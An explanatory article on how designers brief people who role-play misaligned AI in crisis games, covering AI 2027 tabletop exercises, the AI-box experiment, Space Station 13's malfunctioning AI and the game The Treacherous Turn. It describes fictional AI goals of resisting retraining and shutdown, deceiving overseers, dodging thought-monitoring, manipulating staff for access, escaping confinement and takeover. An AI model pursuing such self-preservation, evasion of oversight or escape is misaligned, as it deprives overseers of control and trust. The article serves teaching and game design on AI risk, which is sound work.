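# Briefing AI role-players on hidden goals, capabilities and permitted actions

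## What an AI player's briefing contains

Crisis games about advanced AI are role-playing exercises in which people act out how governments, companies and AI systems might behave as the technology grows more powerful. Most players take human roles, such as a president, a defence minister or the head of an AI laboratory. In some games, a person or a small team plays an AI system. This AI player works from a briefing, given in writing or aloud, which has to cover what the AI wants, what it can do, what it is allowed to try and what it knows.

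The AI role is hard to play because the AI in the story may be far more capable than any human. Steven Adler, in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, describes playing the AI in an exercise that followed AI 2027, a forecast in which self-improving AI becomes superhuman by the end of 2027. "I'm not actually a superintelligence," Adler writes, adding that a real one could probably have improved on every plan. An AI player also tends to have aims that the others must not discover, and has to pursue them while the others, who know the game is about AI going wrong, are watching for it.

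Players can't rely much on common knowledge to play an AI system. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) drew on some 30 sessions of a game with human roles. Many players had at least some idea of what a US president cares about or can do, but not of what technology executives or heads of AI labs care about or can do. An AI system is an even less familiar role, so its briefing has to explain more.

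Many of these games are tabletop exercises, which are facilitated discussions played in rounds. Each round covers a stretch of story time. In Adler's exercise, a dozen people sat round a conference table, and 30 minutes of play represented a few months. Players bargain and then choose their moves, some in public and some known only to the facilitator, who runs the game. The facilitator decides what the moves achieved, which wargamers call adjudication, and describes the new state of the world, from which the next round begins. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) distinguishes four methods of adjudication: free adjudication rests on the umpire's judgement, rigid on fixed rules and data, semi-rigid on rules that the umpire may overrule, and consensual on the shared opinion of umpires and players. A debrief usually follows the last round. In the sessions that Avin and colleagues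 ran, players used it to learn whatever had stayed hidden.

These games often play out a loss-of-control scenario. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses that term for cases in which one or more general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. Such a system needs capabilities that could undermine human control and a propensity to use them that way. The outcome is more likely if the system is misaligned, meaning that its goals conflict with what its developers, its users or society intended. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) separates passive scenarios, in which people hand important decisions to AI systems out of trust or competitive pressure, from active ones, in which the systems work around human oversight or against it. An AI player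 acts out the active kind. The human roles can bring about the passive kind without a scheming AI player.

### The four parts

An invented system can serve as the example throughout. Call it Tern, and let it run on the servers of a large AI company.

The hidden goal is an objective known only to the facilitator and the player who holds it. Tern's might read: *You want never to be retrained, and you will help your developers with anything that does not threaten this.* This tells the player what success is and how to settle conflicts between avoiding retraining and helping the developers. The Tern player would help design a vaccine but, if asked to help train a replacement, would look for a way out. The goal need not be conquest. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, assessed 40 loss-of-control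 scenarios. It found that the literature most concretely describes scenarios that people could still contain, perhaps with heavy losses, while extinction scenarios were rarer and vaguer. A briefing can therefore give an AI player a goal that can be achieved while everyone else survives.

The briefing then lists the AI's capabilities, such as *You can find and exploit flaws in ordinary business software faster than any human team.* The player doesn't need to know how to do this. When the Tern player announces a break-in at a shipping firm, the facilitator takes the skill as given. Some designers put each ability on a capability card, which states what it lets the player do. Granting abilities in the briefing is the main way an ordinary person can play a superhuman system, but a briefing can't give the player superhuman judgement about whom to hack.

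Permitted actions are the moves that the rules let the player attempt. For example, a briefing might include the instruction *Each round, announce one public action and hand the facilitator one secret action in writing.* Some designers also supply an action menu, which lists possible moves and the resources each one requires. Others leave the choice open. In their early, unstructured games, Avin and colleagues limited players only by time and imagination. To keep players realistic without making them timid, they used a rule of thumb that about one action in ten should be something the player thinks the real actor would do with 10% probability. This rule is much harder to apply to a superintelligence than to a defence minister, because nobody has observed how a superintelligence behaves.

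The last part of the briefing tells the player what information it has and lacks, for example: *You can read the company's internal messages, but you do not know what the government has discussed or whether anyone is checking your logs.* Restricting what players see is an old technique. Between 1942 and 1945, the Royal Navy's Western Approaches Tactical Unit gamed submarine attacks on convoys, and the players commanding the escort ships had to view the board through a screen that hid the U-boats' tracks. An AI game can instead let the AI see more than the humans do. Either way, the hidden goal depends on this part of the briefing, because a player who has no idea who is watching can't plan a deception.

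The way players receive their briefing also varies. Avin and colleagues sometimes met each player for 15 to 30 minutes before the session to develop the role, and sometimes just named the available roles and asked players to read up on them. Later they wrote sheets for each organisation and character. Background reading is little help in playing an invented AI. A private meeting seems better suited, since it keeps the goal secret and lets the player ask what it means.

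### Ability, opportunity and permission

A briefing that doesn't distinguish between Tern's capabilities, access and permissions leaves the player unsure what a move can achieve. For example, Tern may be able to write malware but have no network to send it over and be under orders never to try.

Stix and colleagues define capabilities as the behaviours that a system can perform under ideal conditions. Affordances, their word for opportunities, are the resources and openings in the system's surroundings through which it can affect the world. Permissions are its authorisations to use its capabilities through those openings. A system that is good at writing persuasive email can't persuade anyone by email until it has an account. A system may be able to read posts on a social media site without being authorised to publish there. It may also be authorised to publish but unable to do so because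 it has no access to the site.

These distinctions are useful to the AI player because each obstacle calls for a different kind of move. If Tern lacks the ability, it has to wait for a stronger version of itself or help to build one. If it lacks the opportunity, it can ask for network access or talk an employee into granting it. If it lacks only permission, it can act anyway and hope that nobody notices. Stix and colleagues worry about similar moves in real systems. They expect that highly advanced AI might manipulate poorly informed users into granting it more access and authority, or find its own way round the restrictions.

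The word "permitted" can mislead here. Game rules bind the player, while the developers' orders bind the character, and a misaligned character may well disobey. A Tern player who writes malware against the company's orders is playing the part; one who takes three secret actions when the rules allow one is cheating. The briefing should keep the two apart, for instance: *Your developers have forbidden you to write malware. You may do it anyway, and if the security team looks at your logs this round, they will find it.*

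### Unbeatable or idle

A flawed briefing can produce an AI that wins whatever the other players do. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* gives a player's account of an exercise in Washington, also based on AI 2027, that ended this way. The AI went rogue so visibly that the players had the clearest warning they could have hoped for. They shut AI down internationally and unplugged the servers. But the lockdown took a few months, and by then a very capable system was hiding on a handful of computers. At the end, the group largely agreed that the system would outmanoeuvre everyone.

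The writer doesn't mention who played the AI, and the verdict came from a discussion rather than from moves that the other players tried and failed to block. The verdict is better evidence of what the participants believed about superintelligence than of what a superintelligence would do. Their beliefs may be right, and the writer also notes that the players made a mistake by pulling every plug, which switched off any AI that might have competed with the rogue one. Still, if the most drastic response available changes nothing, players have little reason to think hard about their responses. The UK Ministry of Defence wants players' decisions to determine the course of a wargame, and cautions designers against building in assumed answers that the outcome then confirms. If an AI player's briefing reads *you are smarter than everyone here* and the facilitator takes that literally, the game will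 produce such an outcome nearly every time.

The opposite failure is an AI player with nothing useful to do. In the first round, Tern is cut off from the network, under observation and weaker than its overseers, so the best way to pursue its goal is to do good work and wait. A conscientious player then spends half an hour, possibly an hour, being helpful. Adding powers to the sheet won't necessarily fix this. Avin and colleagues saw players become overwhelmed when the range of AI capabilities on offer grew quickly. Some chose at random, some took the first option that seemed good enough, and some fixed on one distant technology. Those players had human roles, but an AI player with forty powers and a vague goal would probably do no better.

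Both failures can occur in the same session. In Adler's exercise the AI grew more capable with every round, so a careless briefing could leave the player idle at the start and unstoppable by the end.

### What the game is for

How much any of this matters depends on the game's purpose, which Avin and colleagues say designers should settle first. AI games can be used to teach, to explore possible futures, to let officials rehearse decisions they may one day face, or to entertain. One session can serve several of these purposes, but the Ministry of Defence quotes 1966 advice from the wargaming author Francis McHugh that designers do better to pick one primary objective, either giving commanders practice in making decisions or giving them information for decisions.

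A briefing that suits one kind of game can spoil another. A single definite goal works well for a class learning what misalignment means, because the debrief has to connect the AI's odd behaviour with the goal that explains it. The same goal could restrict the AI player too much in a game about possible futures, where the organisers hope the player will do something they hadn't thought of. Officials rehearsing a crisis need an AI that puts pressure on the decisions they came to practise, and its player's enjoyment is secondary. In a game played for fun, enjoyment is the main aim, and both sides need a real chance of winning. Aiming for a close finish does damage in serious work. The Ministry of Defence warns that umpires who nudge results towards the average can hide how vulnerable a plan is to bad luck, and a designer who weakens the AI to keep the game exciting runs a similar risk.

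Some exercises have no AI player. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), written for the American research organisation RAND, describes one such scenario, Robot Insurgency, in which players respond as US officials. RAND ran it four times from spring 2025, in two-hour sessions that needed no preparation from participants. In the first of two turns, the officials faced a cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, with no known culprit. In the second, set a week later, they learned that autonomous AI agents were responsible and had begun to take over factories. The agents did not communicate and their motives were unknown, so the players had to guess at their goals and came away wanting to better understand what might motivate a rogue AI. Leaving out the AI player makes an exercise like this easy to repeat with new groups, but it also means that nobody adapts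 the AI's plans to what the officials do, and that players cannot check their guesses against a hidden goal revealed in the debrief.

### The state of the evidence

Evidence about briefing AI players comes from rulebooks, designers' papers and players' reports. Rulebooks are the most exact because they give the wording of goals, powers and limits, but they show only what a designer hoped would happen at the table. Designers' papers draw on many sessions, but the designers are judging their own games, and Avin and colleagues call their findings preliminary. The *Intelligence Rising* page from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk covers the later history of the same game. It credits fixed roles, powers and resources, along with set procedures for resolving actions, with making play more consistent and letting a wider range of people take full part. This testimony is useful,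 but the designers changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much each change contributed.

Players' reports are the only source on what it is like to act on a briefing. Each covers one role in one session, and some were written long afterwards; the Washington player wrote about a year later. The Ministry of Defence warns that wargames are not reproducible and that a single run can teach false lessons, and this caution applies fully to these reports.

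There is no known controlled comparison in which organisers ran the same game repeatedly and changed only the AI player's briefing. The closest study is League and Dawson's *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), which put language models in charge of two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. When the models set their own agendas, they found ways to avoid war, even after the researchers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers gave that side the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons. This suggests that one line about goals can change a whole game, but League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and claim no more than that. Earlier researchers who found frequent nuclear use had also given their models a menu of moves, whereas League and Dawson allowed free-form moves, and nobody has separated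 the effect of the goals from the effect of the menu. League and Dawson propose to do so with a few hundred runs of a single model, varying both the source of the goals and the form of the moves. With people playing the AIs, each run would need a roomful of participants.

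## The AI-box experiment and Space Station 13: two early games with a human-played AI

People played the role of an AI against other people long before anyone ran an exercise on AI 2027. Two of the older games give the AI player nearly opposite briefings. In the AI-box experiment, which dates from 2002, the AI player can only talk, while in Space Station 13, an online game, the AI player can buy acts of sabotage from a price list.

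### The AI-box experiment

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, devised the AI-box experiment to settle an argument about whether developers could safely keep a superhuman AI "in a box", on sealed hardware that let it communicate only with its makers. Yudkowsky thought the AI would talk someone into releasing it. When doubters replied that no words could make them do that, he offered to play the AI in a private text chat lasting at least two hours, with the doubter as gatekeeper. A gatekeeper who held out would receive $10.

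Nathan Russell accepted the offer in March 2002 and David McFadzean in July, for $20. Both games had only two agreed rules, secrecy and the two-hour minimum. Yudkowsky wrote the fuller rules afterwards for anyone who wanted to repeat the test.

Under those rules, the AI player's only goal is to get the gatekeeper to release the AI knowingly and voluntarily. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release doesn't count. Neither does persuading the gatekeeper to accept a blueprint for a nanotechnology device or grant a restricted internet connection, even though a real AI could use either to escape.

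The AI player may promise the gatekeeper anything within the fiction, but may not promise real rewards, pay the gatekeeper after the game, get a third party to pay or make real threats. The AI player may lie, and the gatekeeper cannot check whether the AI is honest. The gatekeeper must keep talking for the agreed time but may resist by any means, including bad logic, flat refusal and dropping out of character. Only one person plays the gatekeeper, who has the power and the right to release the AI and may not consult friends.

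The game has no facilitator, so under the rules the AI player decides most of what is true in the story. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say "here it is", and both players treat the cure as real. The AI player also decides the results of any tests on the cure, what the gatekeeper finds on inspecting the AI's source code, and how the AI was built. The gatekeeper can't contradict any of this but doesn't have to care about it. The gatekeeper has the final word in disputes about the rules themselves.

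This is a generous way to grant superhuman ability, and it works only because no claimed fact can win the game. In a crisis game with ten roles, a player who could declare that the firewall had failed would settle the outcome alone. Everyone in the box game knows that the AI wants to get out, but the rules don't require its player to decide what it would do next, which most later briefings need.

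Yudkowsky won both of the 2002 games, then played three more against people who had offered thousands of dollars, winning the first and losing the other two. Other people have played since, and *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* is a gatekeeper's account of losing to a different AI player.

Little is known about what happened in the conversations, because neither side may reveal anything but the outcome unless both agree. Yudkowsky wanted to stop onlookers from reading a transcript and deciding that they would have held firm. The rule also stops anyone from finding out why the AI player won, or whether the power to invent test results contributed.

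Yudkowsky calls the results anecdotal, and the choice of opponents makes them even harder to interpret. Yudkowsky's stated policy was to play only people who favoured boxing as a safety measure and couldn't imagine being persuaded. The last three opponents seemed to Yudkowsky more curious than convinced, and two of them kept the AI in the box. The stakes had also changed, and five games are too few to tell whether these differences or luck explain the results. Hal Finney, who had read the rules, suggested that outsiders question each gatekeeper in public beforehand, which would at least have put the gatekeeper's commitment on record.

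The game also tells us more when the AI player escapes than when they fail. If an ordinary person can sometimes talk their way out, a far more persuasive system probably could too, but after a failure, a defender of the original claim can still argue that a superintelligence would have done better.

Yudkowsky meant the contest to resolve a disputed question, not to be balanced, so it is a legitimate answer if one party has no chance of winning. The rules are loose in places. A gatekeeper could type a single letter after every message without reading it, which a later ruleset bans, along with browsing other sites during the game. Yudkowsky also suggested variants that nobody had yet tried, including a committee of gatekeepers and a version in which a smuggled escape does count. The latter would need a third person, in effect a facilitator, to read the chat and judge whether the AI had got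 out.

### Space Station 13: laws and secret objectives

Space Station 13 is a multiplayer game whose players crew a space station in roles such as engineer, chemist and security officer. One of them can play the station's AI. Volunteer groups maintain many versions of the game, known as codebases, with different rules. The prices and powers below come from two player-written guides, BeeStation Wiki's *Guide to malfunction* (as of June 2026) and Nova Sector 13's *Malfunctioning AI* (as of May 2026).

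The AI has no body. According to Space Station 13 Wiki's *Artificial Intelligence*, it watches the station through a movable viewpoint tied to the security cameras and operates electronic devices remotely. BeeStation Wiki's *AI* sums up the job as "tracking people and opening doors." For physical work, the AI relies on cyborgs, which are robots that other players control.

In an ordinary round the AI serves the crew under a written list of laws, many of them modelled on Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. The list works as a standing briefing, and crew members can edit it in the middle of a round by uploading new laws. Since laws can conflict, each has a rank. Monkestation Wiki's *silicon policy* gives the order for one codebase:

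1. Law 0, where there is one.
2. Hacked laws, which saboteurs upload.
3. Ion laws, which come from random events and are often absurd.
4. Core laws, the AI's normal set, numbered from 1.
5. Supplied laws, which the crew adds, numbered from 19.

Ranking the laws determines which one takes priority, but it doesn't define their terms. On Monkestation, the usual laws protect the crew, and anyone on the crew manifest counts as crew. The AI can view and edit personnel records, so a player might delete an engineer's record and then claim the laws no longer protect that engineer. The policy therefore forbids the AI to remove any records and treats doing so as a breach of Law 1.

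In some rounds the game secretly makes the AI malfunction and gives its player an objective. On BeeStation the possible objectives are:

- letting no organic life form escape alive on the shuttle that ends the round
- keeping all non-human species off that shuttle
- having at least eight active cyborgs under the AI's control
- keeping a named person alive but off the shuttle
- killing a named crew member

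The objective takes effect through Law 0, so it outranks every other law. A cyborg taken over by a malfunctioning AI receives a matching law, "Accomplish your AI's objectives at all costs." The crew cannot override the objective by writing a better law. BeeStation Wiki's *AI modules* describes an upload declaring that only one named person is human, which normally outranks the core laws but has no effect on a traitor AI. According to Nova Sector 13's *AI Module*, even a full purge of the laws leaves a malfunctioning AI's Law 0 in place.

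This is an unusually clear briefing for the player. The ordinary laws still describe the loyal AI that the player has to imitate, and Law 0 specifies when to stop imitating it. The crew is also in a harder position than the other players in most crisis games, who already suspect the AI. A Space Station 13 crew has played many rounds in which the AI was loyal, and they need it to open doors, so treating it as an enemy from the start would have drawbacks.

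### The price list

A malfunctioning AI starts with 50 points of processing time. It earns 10 more for each area power controller it hacks. These are the wall-mounted boxes that supply electricity to each part of the station, and hacking one takes about a minute. The points buy special abilities, which BeeStation priced as follows in June 2026:

| Ability | Cost | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Doomsday device | 130 | Kills all organic life on the station after a 450-second countdown |
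| Robotic factory | 100 | Turns captured humans into loyal cyborgs, one a minute; the AI can no longer leave its core for a power controller |
| Air alarm override | 50 | Removes the safety limits on the air supply |
| Camera upgrade | 35 | Gives all cameras X-ray and night vision |
| Enhanced surveillance | 30 | Lets the AI hear conversations near the cameras it is using |
| Station lockdown | 30 | Shuts and electrifies the doors for 90 seconds |
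| Turret upgrade | 30 | Makes the defensive guns tougher and roughly doubles their damage |
| Mech domination | 30 | Moves the AI permanently into a piloted fighting machine |
| Machine override | 30 | Makes machines attack people; four uses |
| Destroy construction devices | 25 | Blows up the handheld tools that can cut into the AI's core; works once |
| Thermal sensor override | 25 | Stops fire alarms from detecting fires |
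| Machine overload | 20 | Makes machines explode; two uses |
| Blackout | 15 | Knocks out lights across the station; three uses |
| Camera repair | 10 | Restores broken cameras; 20 uses |

Nova Sector 13 charges the same prices but allows two machine overrides and 30 camera repairs.

The AI can spend its starting 50 points on better cameras and a blackout, or on a lockdown and an overload, but not on the doomsday device, its strongest ability. That requires eight hacked controllers, which takes about eight minutes if the AI hacks them one at a time. Each hack leaves a visible mark. On Nova Sector 13, a hacked controller turns dark blue with blinking red lights, and anyone who walks past can raise the alarm. A player who wants the device therefore has to leave eight visibly hacked controllers around the station, preferably in rooms that nobody visits.

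The AI can also spend 30 points on enhanced surveillance. Without it, the AI can watch two officers whispering in a corridor but can't hear them. The upgrade becomes worthwhile when crews suspect the AI, because they often stop using their radios and plan in person.

The crew's surest way to stop the AI is to get past reinforced walls and automatic guns, break into its core and destroy it. Crew members can also cut the cameras, disable the wire through which the AI commands a cyborg, or destroy cyborgs from a control console. If its core is about to be destroyed, the AI can survive by moving into a hacked controller, but it can't use its purchased abilities there. The crew can then smash that controller or capture the AI on a portable card. Starting the doomsday device alerts everyone and makes the crew's tracking devices point to the AI. The crew then has seven and a half minutes to stop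 the countdown by killing the AI or forcing it out of its core.

### How the designers adjusted the role

The best-explained change concerns an AI role that came with a secret goal and permission to pursue it, but little means of doing so after discovery. Arrow768 (2018), a developer on the Aurora Station codebase, complained that an AI in the ordinary traitor role had the same laws as a malfunctioning AI but none of its powers. Once the crew found it out, it could only bolt the doors to its core and "delay the inevitable." Arrow768 wrote a code change that barred AIs from the traitor role and added a new type of round combining traitors with a malfunctioning AI, hoping both would play more creatively.

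Point costs have also changed, often without a recorded reason. An edit to Yogstation Wiki's *Guide to malfunction* (2013) notes new powers, changed costs and the end of "deficit-spending". Advice in the guides is sometimes out of date. The BeeStation and Nova Sector 13 guides both recommend buying machine overload six times for 90 points, or 15 each, although both now list it at 20. A player who follows that advice will be 30 points short. Paper briefings can have the same problem if an organiser changes a cost on one sheet but not another.

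An undated proposal, *A Re-Imagining of the AI Malf Antag*, would scrap points. The AI would queue abilities and wait for them, at a starting rate of one minute for each point they required under the points system. Doomsday would take 130 minutes, or 40 with three hacked controllers speeding up the work. The AI would have to plan ahead, since it could no longer spend points on a defence when attacked. The crew could slow the AI down by destroying hacked controllers. Under the points system, destroying a controller late does little good, because the AI keeps the 10 points it gained from hacking it.

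Software enforces all of this, including any mistakes. In tgstation's *Malf AI overload blacklists*, a contributor to another codebase had to add shuttle consoles and the gateway console to the list of machines that the AI can't blow up, because the ability's code had never checked whether a machine was supposed to be indestructible. In a tabletop game, the facilitator could have refused the move.

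### Speech against a priced menu

An AI-box player can claim any power, but the claim has no effect until the gatekeeper decides to act on it. A malfunctioning AI on BeeStation has to earn each special power, which then works whether or not anyone believes what the AI says. Even a player who lies badly can get a doomsday device with eight well-hidden hacks. This makes the role playable by many more people, but largely limits them to moves that a programmer anticipated. The box player can try anything that fits in a text message, but has to rely on their own wits to make it work.

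## The Treacherous Turn: a full rulebook for playing a misaligned AI

The Treacherous Turn is an open-source tabletop role-playing game, finished in 2023, in which the players jointly control one misaligned AI. As in Dungeons & Dragons, the players describe what their character tries to do, and a facilitator, here called the game master, describes how the world responds, including every human who might stop the AI. The name is philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for the moment when an AI that cooperated while weak turns on its makers because it has become strong enough to win.

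With this casting, everyone at the table in The Treacherous Turn knows what the AI is planning, so the players can plot aloud. They only have to deceive fictional characters, whereas the malfunctioning AI's player in Space Station 13 has to fool other players. The game master has to listen to the plot and then play a security engineer who hasn't heard it.

### Kokotajlo's idea

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later built an exercise around AI 2027, sketched the game in *Two AI-risk-related game design ideas*. Most of his suggestions for whoever might build it are ways to let ordinary people play an AI that is faster and smarter than they are.

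Speed is the easier half of the problem. The players could stop the story's clock at any time, talk for as long as they liked and question the game master about the setting. The AI would have a statistic for its running speed, and a fast enough AI could do a year's research and design a 3D-printable gun in an instant of story time. These pauses keep nobody waiting because all the players are the AI, whereas in a crisis game with a dozen roles, everyone else would have to wait.

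To give the players better judgement, Kokotajlo proposed "undo" tokens. Each time the AI improved itself, the players would gain a token that could cancel their last action, and they could use several at once to go back further. In the story, the AI foresaw that the cancelled move would go badly and never made it. This rule comes close to giving the players superhuman judgement. Suppose a plan has a 30% chance of working. Two tokens allow three attempts, and if these are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. In practice the players would do better, because they would learn from each failure, for example which nurse reports everything to the manager. The rule would be harder to use against human opponents, who would have to forget what they had seen.

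Another suggestion is for the game master to take some of the players to another room if the AI has copies that can't communicate. If the developers have tools for reading the AI's thoughts, the suggestion is to make certain words taboo at the table. A player who said one would raise the alarm, and the list would grow as the game went on. The taboo rule depends on having several players, because their conversation represents the AI's thinking and the game master can listen to it. One person playing an AI could scheme in silence.

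The AI would have statistics for skills such as hacking and modelling humans, but not for strength. Raising them would be a large part of the game and risky, because some improvements might produce a new AI that didn't share the old one's values. The players would then face the same alignment problem as the AI's makers. Kokotajlo also suggested that some AIs could have been trained with partial success, for example leaving them with an absolute bar on killing anyone directly. This rule would be useful in any AI player's briefing, since it rules out the crudest plans but still leaves the player dangerous.

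One reader who commented on the sketch thought that an adversary smarter than the players would be hard to simulate, and that a successful simulation would be no fun because the players would lose. Kokotajlo's game largely avoids this by casting the players as the AI. Another reader, citing work by Avin and colleagues, warned that role-playing games tend to follow human-like motives and a good story rather than what is likely, especially when nobody knows what an advanced AI would do. Casting the players as the AI doesn't solve this problem and may make it worse, since four people who enjoy playing a villain have reason to act like one. Kokotajlo expected the game master's job to be very hard at first for a related reason, because the world of an AI takeover is unfamiliar and tested scenarios would take time to build up.

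### Recruiting a stronger player

The second idea in the sketch, Summon Greater Player, gives the AI superhuman ability in a different way. It would be a new mode for StarCraft, a strategy video game in which players build bases and armies. Two to six players of similar skill start a normal match, but any of them can build a supercomputer, which brings in a player from a higher skill level to play the AI. The AI player starts with only that supercomputer and is eliminated if they ever control no supercomputers.

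The newcomer's briefing tells them only whether they are aligned, which they keep secret. An aligned newcomer wins if their summoner wins, while an unaligned one wins only if everyone else loses. The software decides the newcomer's alignment at random. Misalignment is likely by default, but each alignment research centre the summoner has built makes it less likely.

To benefit, a summoner has to give the newcomer some units, and will probably surround the supercomputer with tanks and threaten to destroy it if the newcomer doesn't help. The newcomer can escape this threat by building more supercomputers, so the summoner has a reason not to give them any workers, but a player without workers isn't much help in a war. The summoner's rivals can also send the newcomer workers.

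In this design, the newcomer really is better at the game than the person trying to control them, so nobody has to pretend that the AI is clever. The two-line goal is also enough to make the newcomer's early behaviour ambiguous, since aligned and unaligned newcomers both have reason to be helpful while the tanks are there. But the method needs an activity with a reliable ranking of players, such as StarCraft, so it wouldn't work for negotiating a treaty on AI. Even in StarCraft, the gap between a good player and an excellent one is tiny compared with the gap between people and a superintelligence.

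### The AI's character sheet

The takeover game was the one that people built. It began as a project that Kokotajlo mentored at AI Safety Camp, a programme where small teams work on AI safety. A team that included project manager Aemilia Dixon and lead designer iris holloway then expanded it into a complete game (Kokotajlo, 2023, *The Treacherous Turn is finished*). The rulebook has four chapters, with instructions for playing an artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a group and advice for the game master on portraying the world around it (The Treacherous Turn, *Downloads*).

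In this game, the whole group keeps a single record of the AI, whereas most role-playing games have one character sheet per player. The Treacherous Turn's *Web Tool* describes an online version with four parts, which everyone can view and edit at the same time. The table shows these parts, with invented entries on the right for an AI confined to a nursing home.

| Part of the sheet | What it records | Invented entry |
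|---|---|---|
| Info | Basic facts about the campaign, and notes on the world | "Score rises when people show happiness. We can see a street through the front window." |
| Specialisations | The AI's fields of expertise, called theories, with the upgrades and insights gained in each | "Physical theory, held by Priya. Insight: residents smile more when the lounge is warm." |
| Event log | Plans under discussion, with any rules that apply to them; plans carried out turn green | "Ask a visitor to hold a phone up to our camera. Not yet tried." |
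| Compute tracker | Computing power spent, calculations under way or finished, and the current turn | "Turn 4: two points on predicting who visits on Sunday. Ready next turn." |

Each player typically controls one specialisation and looks after its upgrades and insights. The player who controls physical theory, for example, has a reason to speak when the group discusses a locked door. Sharing out the AI's abilities also makes the growing list less likely to overwhelm any one person.

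The event log separates ideas from actions. Players can write down six ways of reaching the street, argue about them and commit to one, and the entries they mark green form a rough history of what the AI has done. The log would be useful in a debrief because it also preserves the plans that the AI considered and dropped, which only one player knows in most crisis games.

### Computing power and time

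The players spend compute points on computational actions, which the AI carries out by thinking rather than acting on the world. The tool has templates for the most common ones. Compute is the AI's budget, like processing time in Space Station 13, but the players combine the standard actions with plans of their own.

The compute tracker is mainly for what the rules call long mode, in which the game moves forward in turns and the AI's calculations take time to finish. Long mode suits an AI that spends weeks improving itself. It would work poorly for a conversation with a suspicious nurse, which plays out one sentence at a time, so the group can skip the tracker in scenes like that.

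The tool also tracks story time and background events for the game master. Scheduled events give the AI a reason to act. If an engineer is due to inspect the system on turn ten, a group that spends nine turns on research has to face the inspection with whatever it has learned by then. A crisis game could use the same device to deal with an idle AI player. Telling the player that the company will replace the AI in round four makes doing good work and waiting a much less attractive plan.

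The game master plays all the humans, so what those humans notice depends on one person's judgement. The tool also rolls dice for the game master, so chance affects what happens too. This is close to what the UK Ministry of Defence calls semi-rigid adjudication. The dice give some protection against a game master who has heard the whole plan and unintentionally makes the guards a little too alert, or who likes the plan and makes them not alert enough.

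### A Game Called Reality

In the starter scenario, A Game Called Reality, the players act as an AI built to play games, which finds itself in an unfamiliar kind of game. Its job is to maximise its score, which is the number of expressions of human happiness. In the version the designers offered to playtesters, the AI is deployed in a nursing home. It has seen what looks like a much larger game world outside but cannot reach it, and during play it tries to find the internet, learn about that world and escape.

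The scenario gives the players their goal, so they don't have to invent a motive. The goal is misaligned because it counts expressions of happiness rather than happiness itself, though nothing in it is hostile. A standard worry in AI safety is that a system trained to raise a measurement may raise it in ways its makers would hate. A resident who laughs at a joke adds to the score, and a resident who smiles because the AI won't turn the heating on otherwise may add to it too. The players can discover this problem for themselves in the first half hour.

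The goal also gives the AI a reason to escape. A nursing home has a limited number of faces, while a street has more and the internet has billions. Being switched off would end the scoring. Players who take the score seriously will therefore try to escape and avoid shutdown, even if neither is written on the sheet. In the AI-box experiment, by contrast, the rules tell the AI player to get out.

The players must therefore first decide how to divide their effort between the residents in the lounge and the world beyond the window. Cheering up the residents is safe, scores immediately and earns the staff's trust. Exploring offers far more later but could alarm someone. A cautious group might do both by becoming so popular that the staff want to give it more equipment.

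The AI starts with physical, agentic and epistemic theory, which, judging by their names, cover the material world, the behaviour of other agents, and knowledge and reasoning. It has no digital theory, although many of the obstacles are digital. This leaves it badly equipped for hacking, which is most people's first idea when told that they are an AI. The players therefore have to work through people and objects. They might study which visitors carry phones, persuade a visitor to connect a device, or work out from a delivery van that supplies come from somewhere. A designer who wants inventive play from an AI player could likewise give the AI three strengths and withhold the one that everybody expects.

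The AI's view of the world is the hardest part to play. The players know what a nursing home and the internet are, but their character doesn't, and it believes that it is in a game. If a player says "let's find the router" in the first minute, the group is using knowledge that the AI should have had to discover. One remedy is to make the players say what the AI has observed that would lead it to the idea. The problem is smaller when the character is a modern language model, which would have read about routers in training. Kokotajlo joked in 2023 that game masters would soon need only to give today's date, name the latest AI system, tell the players that they are secretly misaligned and ask what they do. Players do now have plenty of background knowledge, but that briefing leaves out the goal. They would know that they want something their makers don't, but would still have to decide what.

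The scenario starts in a stage called Confinement and is meant for beginners. Its tone is light, progress comes easily, players learn from setbacks rather than being punished for them, and the rules reward risky and outlandish plans. These choices are sensible for a first session, but they also mean that a successful escape from the nursing home is no evidence that a real AI could escape.

### Several people, one mind

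Sharing the role makes the AI easier to play. Someone who plays an AI alone has to come up with cunning moves on demand, often while a dozen people wait. A group can check a plan for flaws before trying it, and a player who runs out of ideas can leave the next move to someone else. Shy players and bad liars can take part fully, because they never have to lie to anyone except the game master's characters.

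A group is also slower than one person, and its members may disagree about what the AI wants. In the nursing home, one player may think a forced smile counts while another thinks it doesn't, and if they argue every turn, the AI seems less like a single-minded optimiser. A crisis game that has a group play the AI would have to settle such questions in the briefing or name one player to decide. It would also have to give the group its own room, so that it can plan without the other players overhearing.

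The larger loss is that no players take the side of the humans opposing the AI. The game master runs all the defenders as well as the rest of the world, so the defenders are only as good as that one person makes them. No player gets to practise spotting a deceptive AI or deciding whether to shut one down. The Treacherous Turn is therefore a poor model for an exercise aimed at officials, though its character sheet would transfer well.

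The rules also take time to learn. Players encounter theories, upgrades, insights, compute points and long mode before they know whether they like the game, and the web tool is better than pencil and paper only once they have learned to use it. The designers planned playtests of three to four hours, with a second session a week later. A long rulebook is also harder to keep correct. In *Quick fix*, iris (2023) reports restoring page 19 to the accessible edition, which had been released without it.

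### Evidence from play

There is no known published account of a session. The designers recruited playtesters online and said they might pay outside groups for audio recordings of complete games, so recordings may once have existed. The announcement thanks many playtesters but doesn't describe what they did, how often the AI won or which rules the team changed as a result.

Public reaction to the announcement focused more on how it presented the game than on how the game played. One reader relayed a local chat group's complaint that it put usefulness for AI safety ahead of fun. The reader had shared some of that concern until reading the start of the rulebook. Kokotajlo replied that the team had optimised the game almost entirely for fun, because it would be useless otherwise, and that realism made it more fun. Another reader asked whether anyone had given GPT-4 the rules and invited it to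 play. Kokotajlo didn't know of anyone who had.

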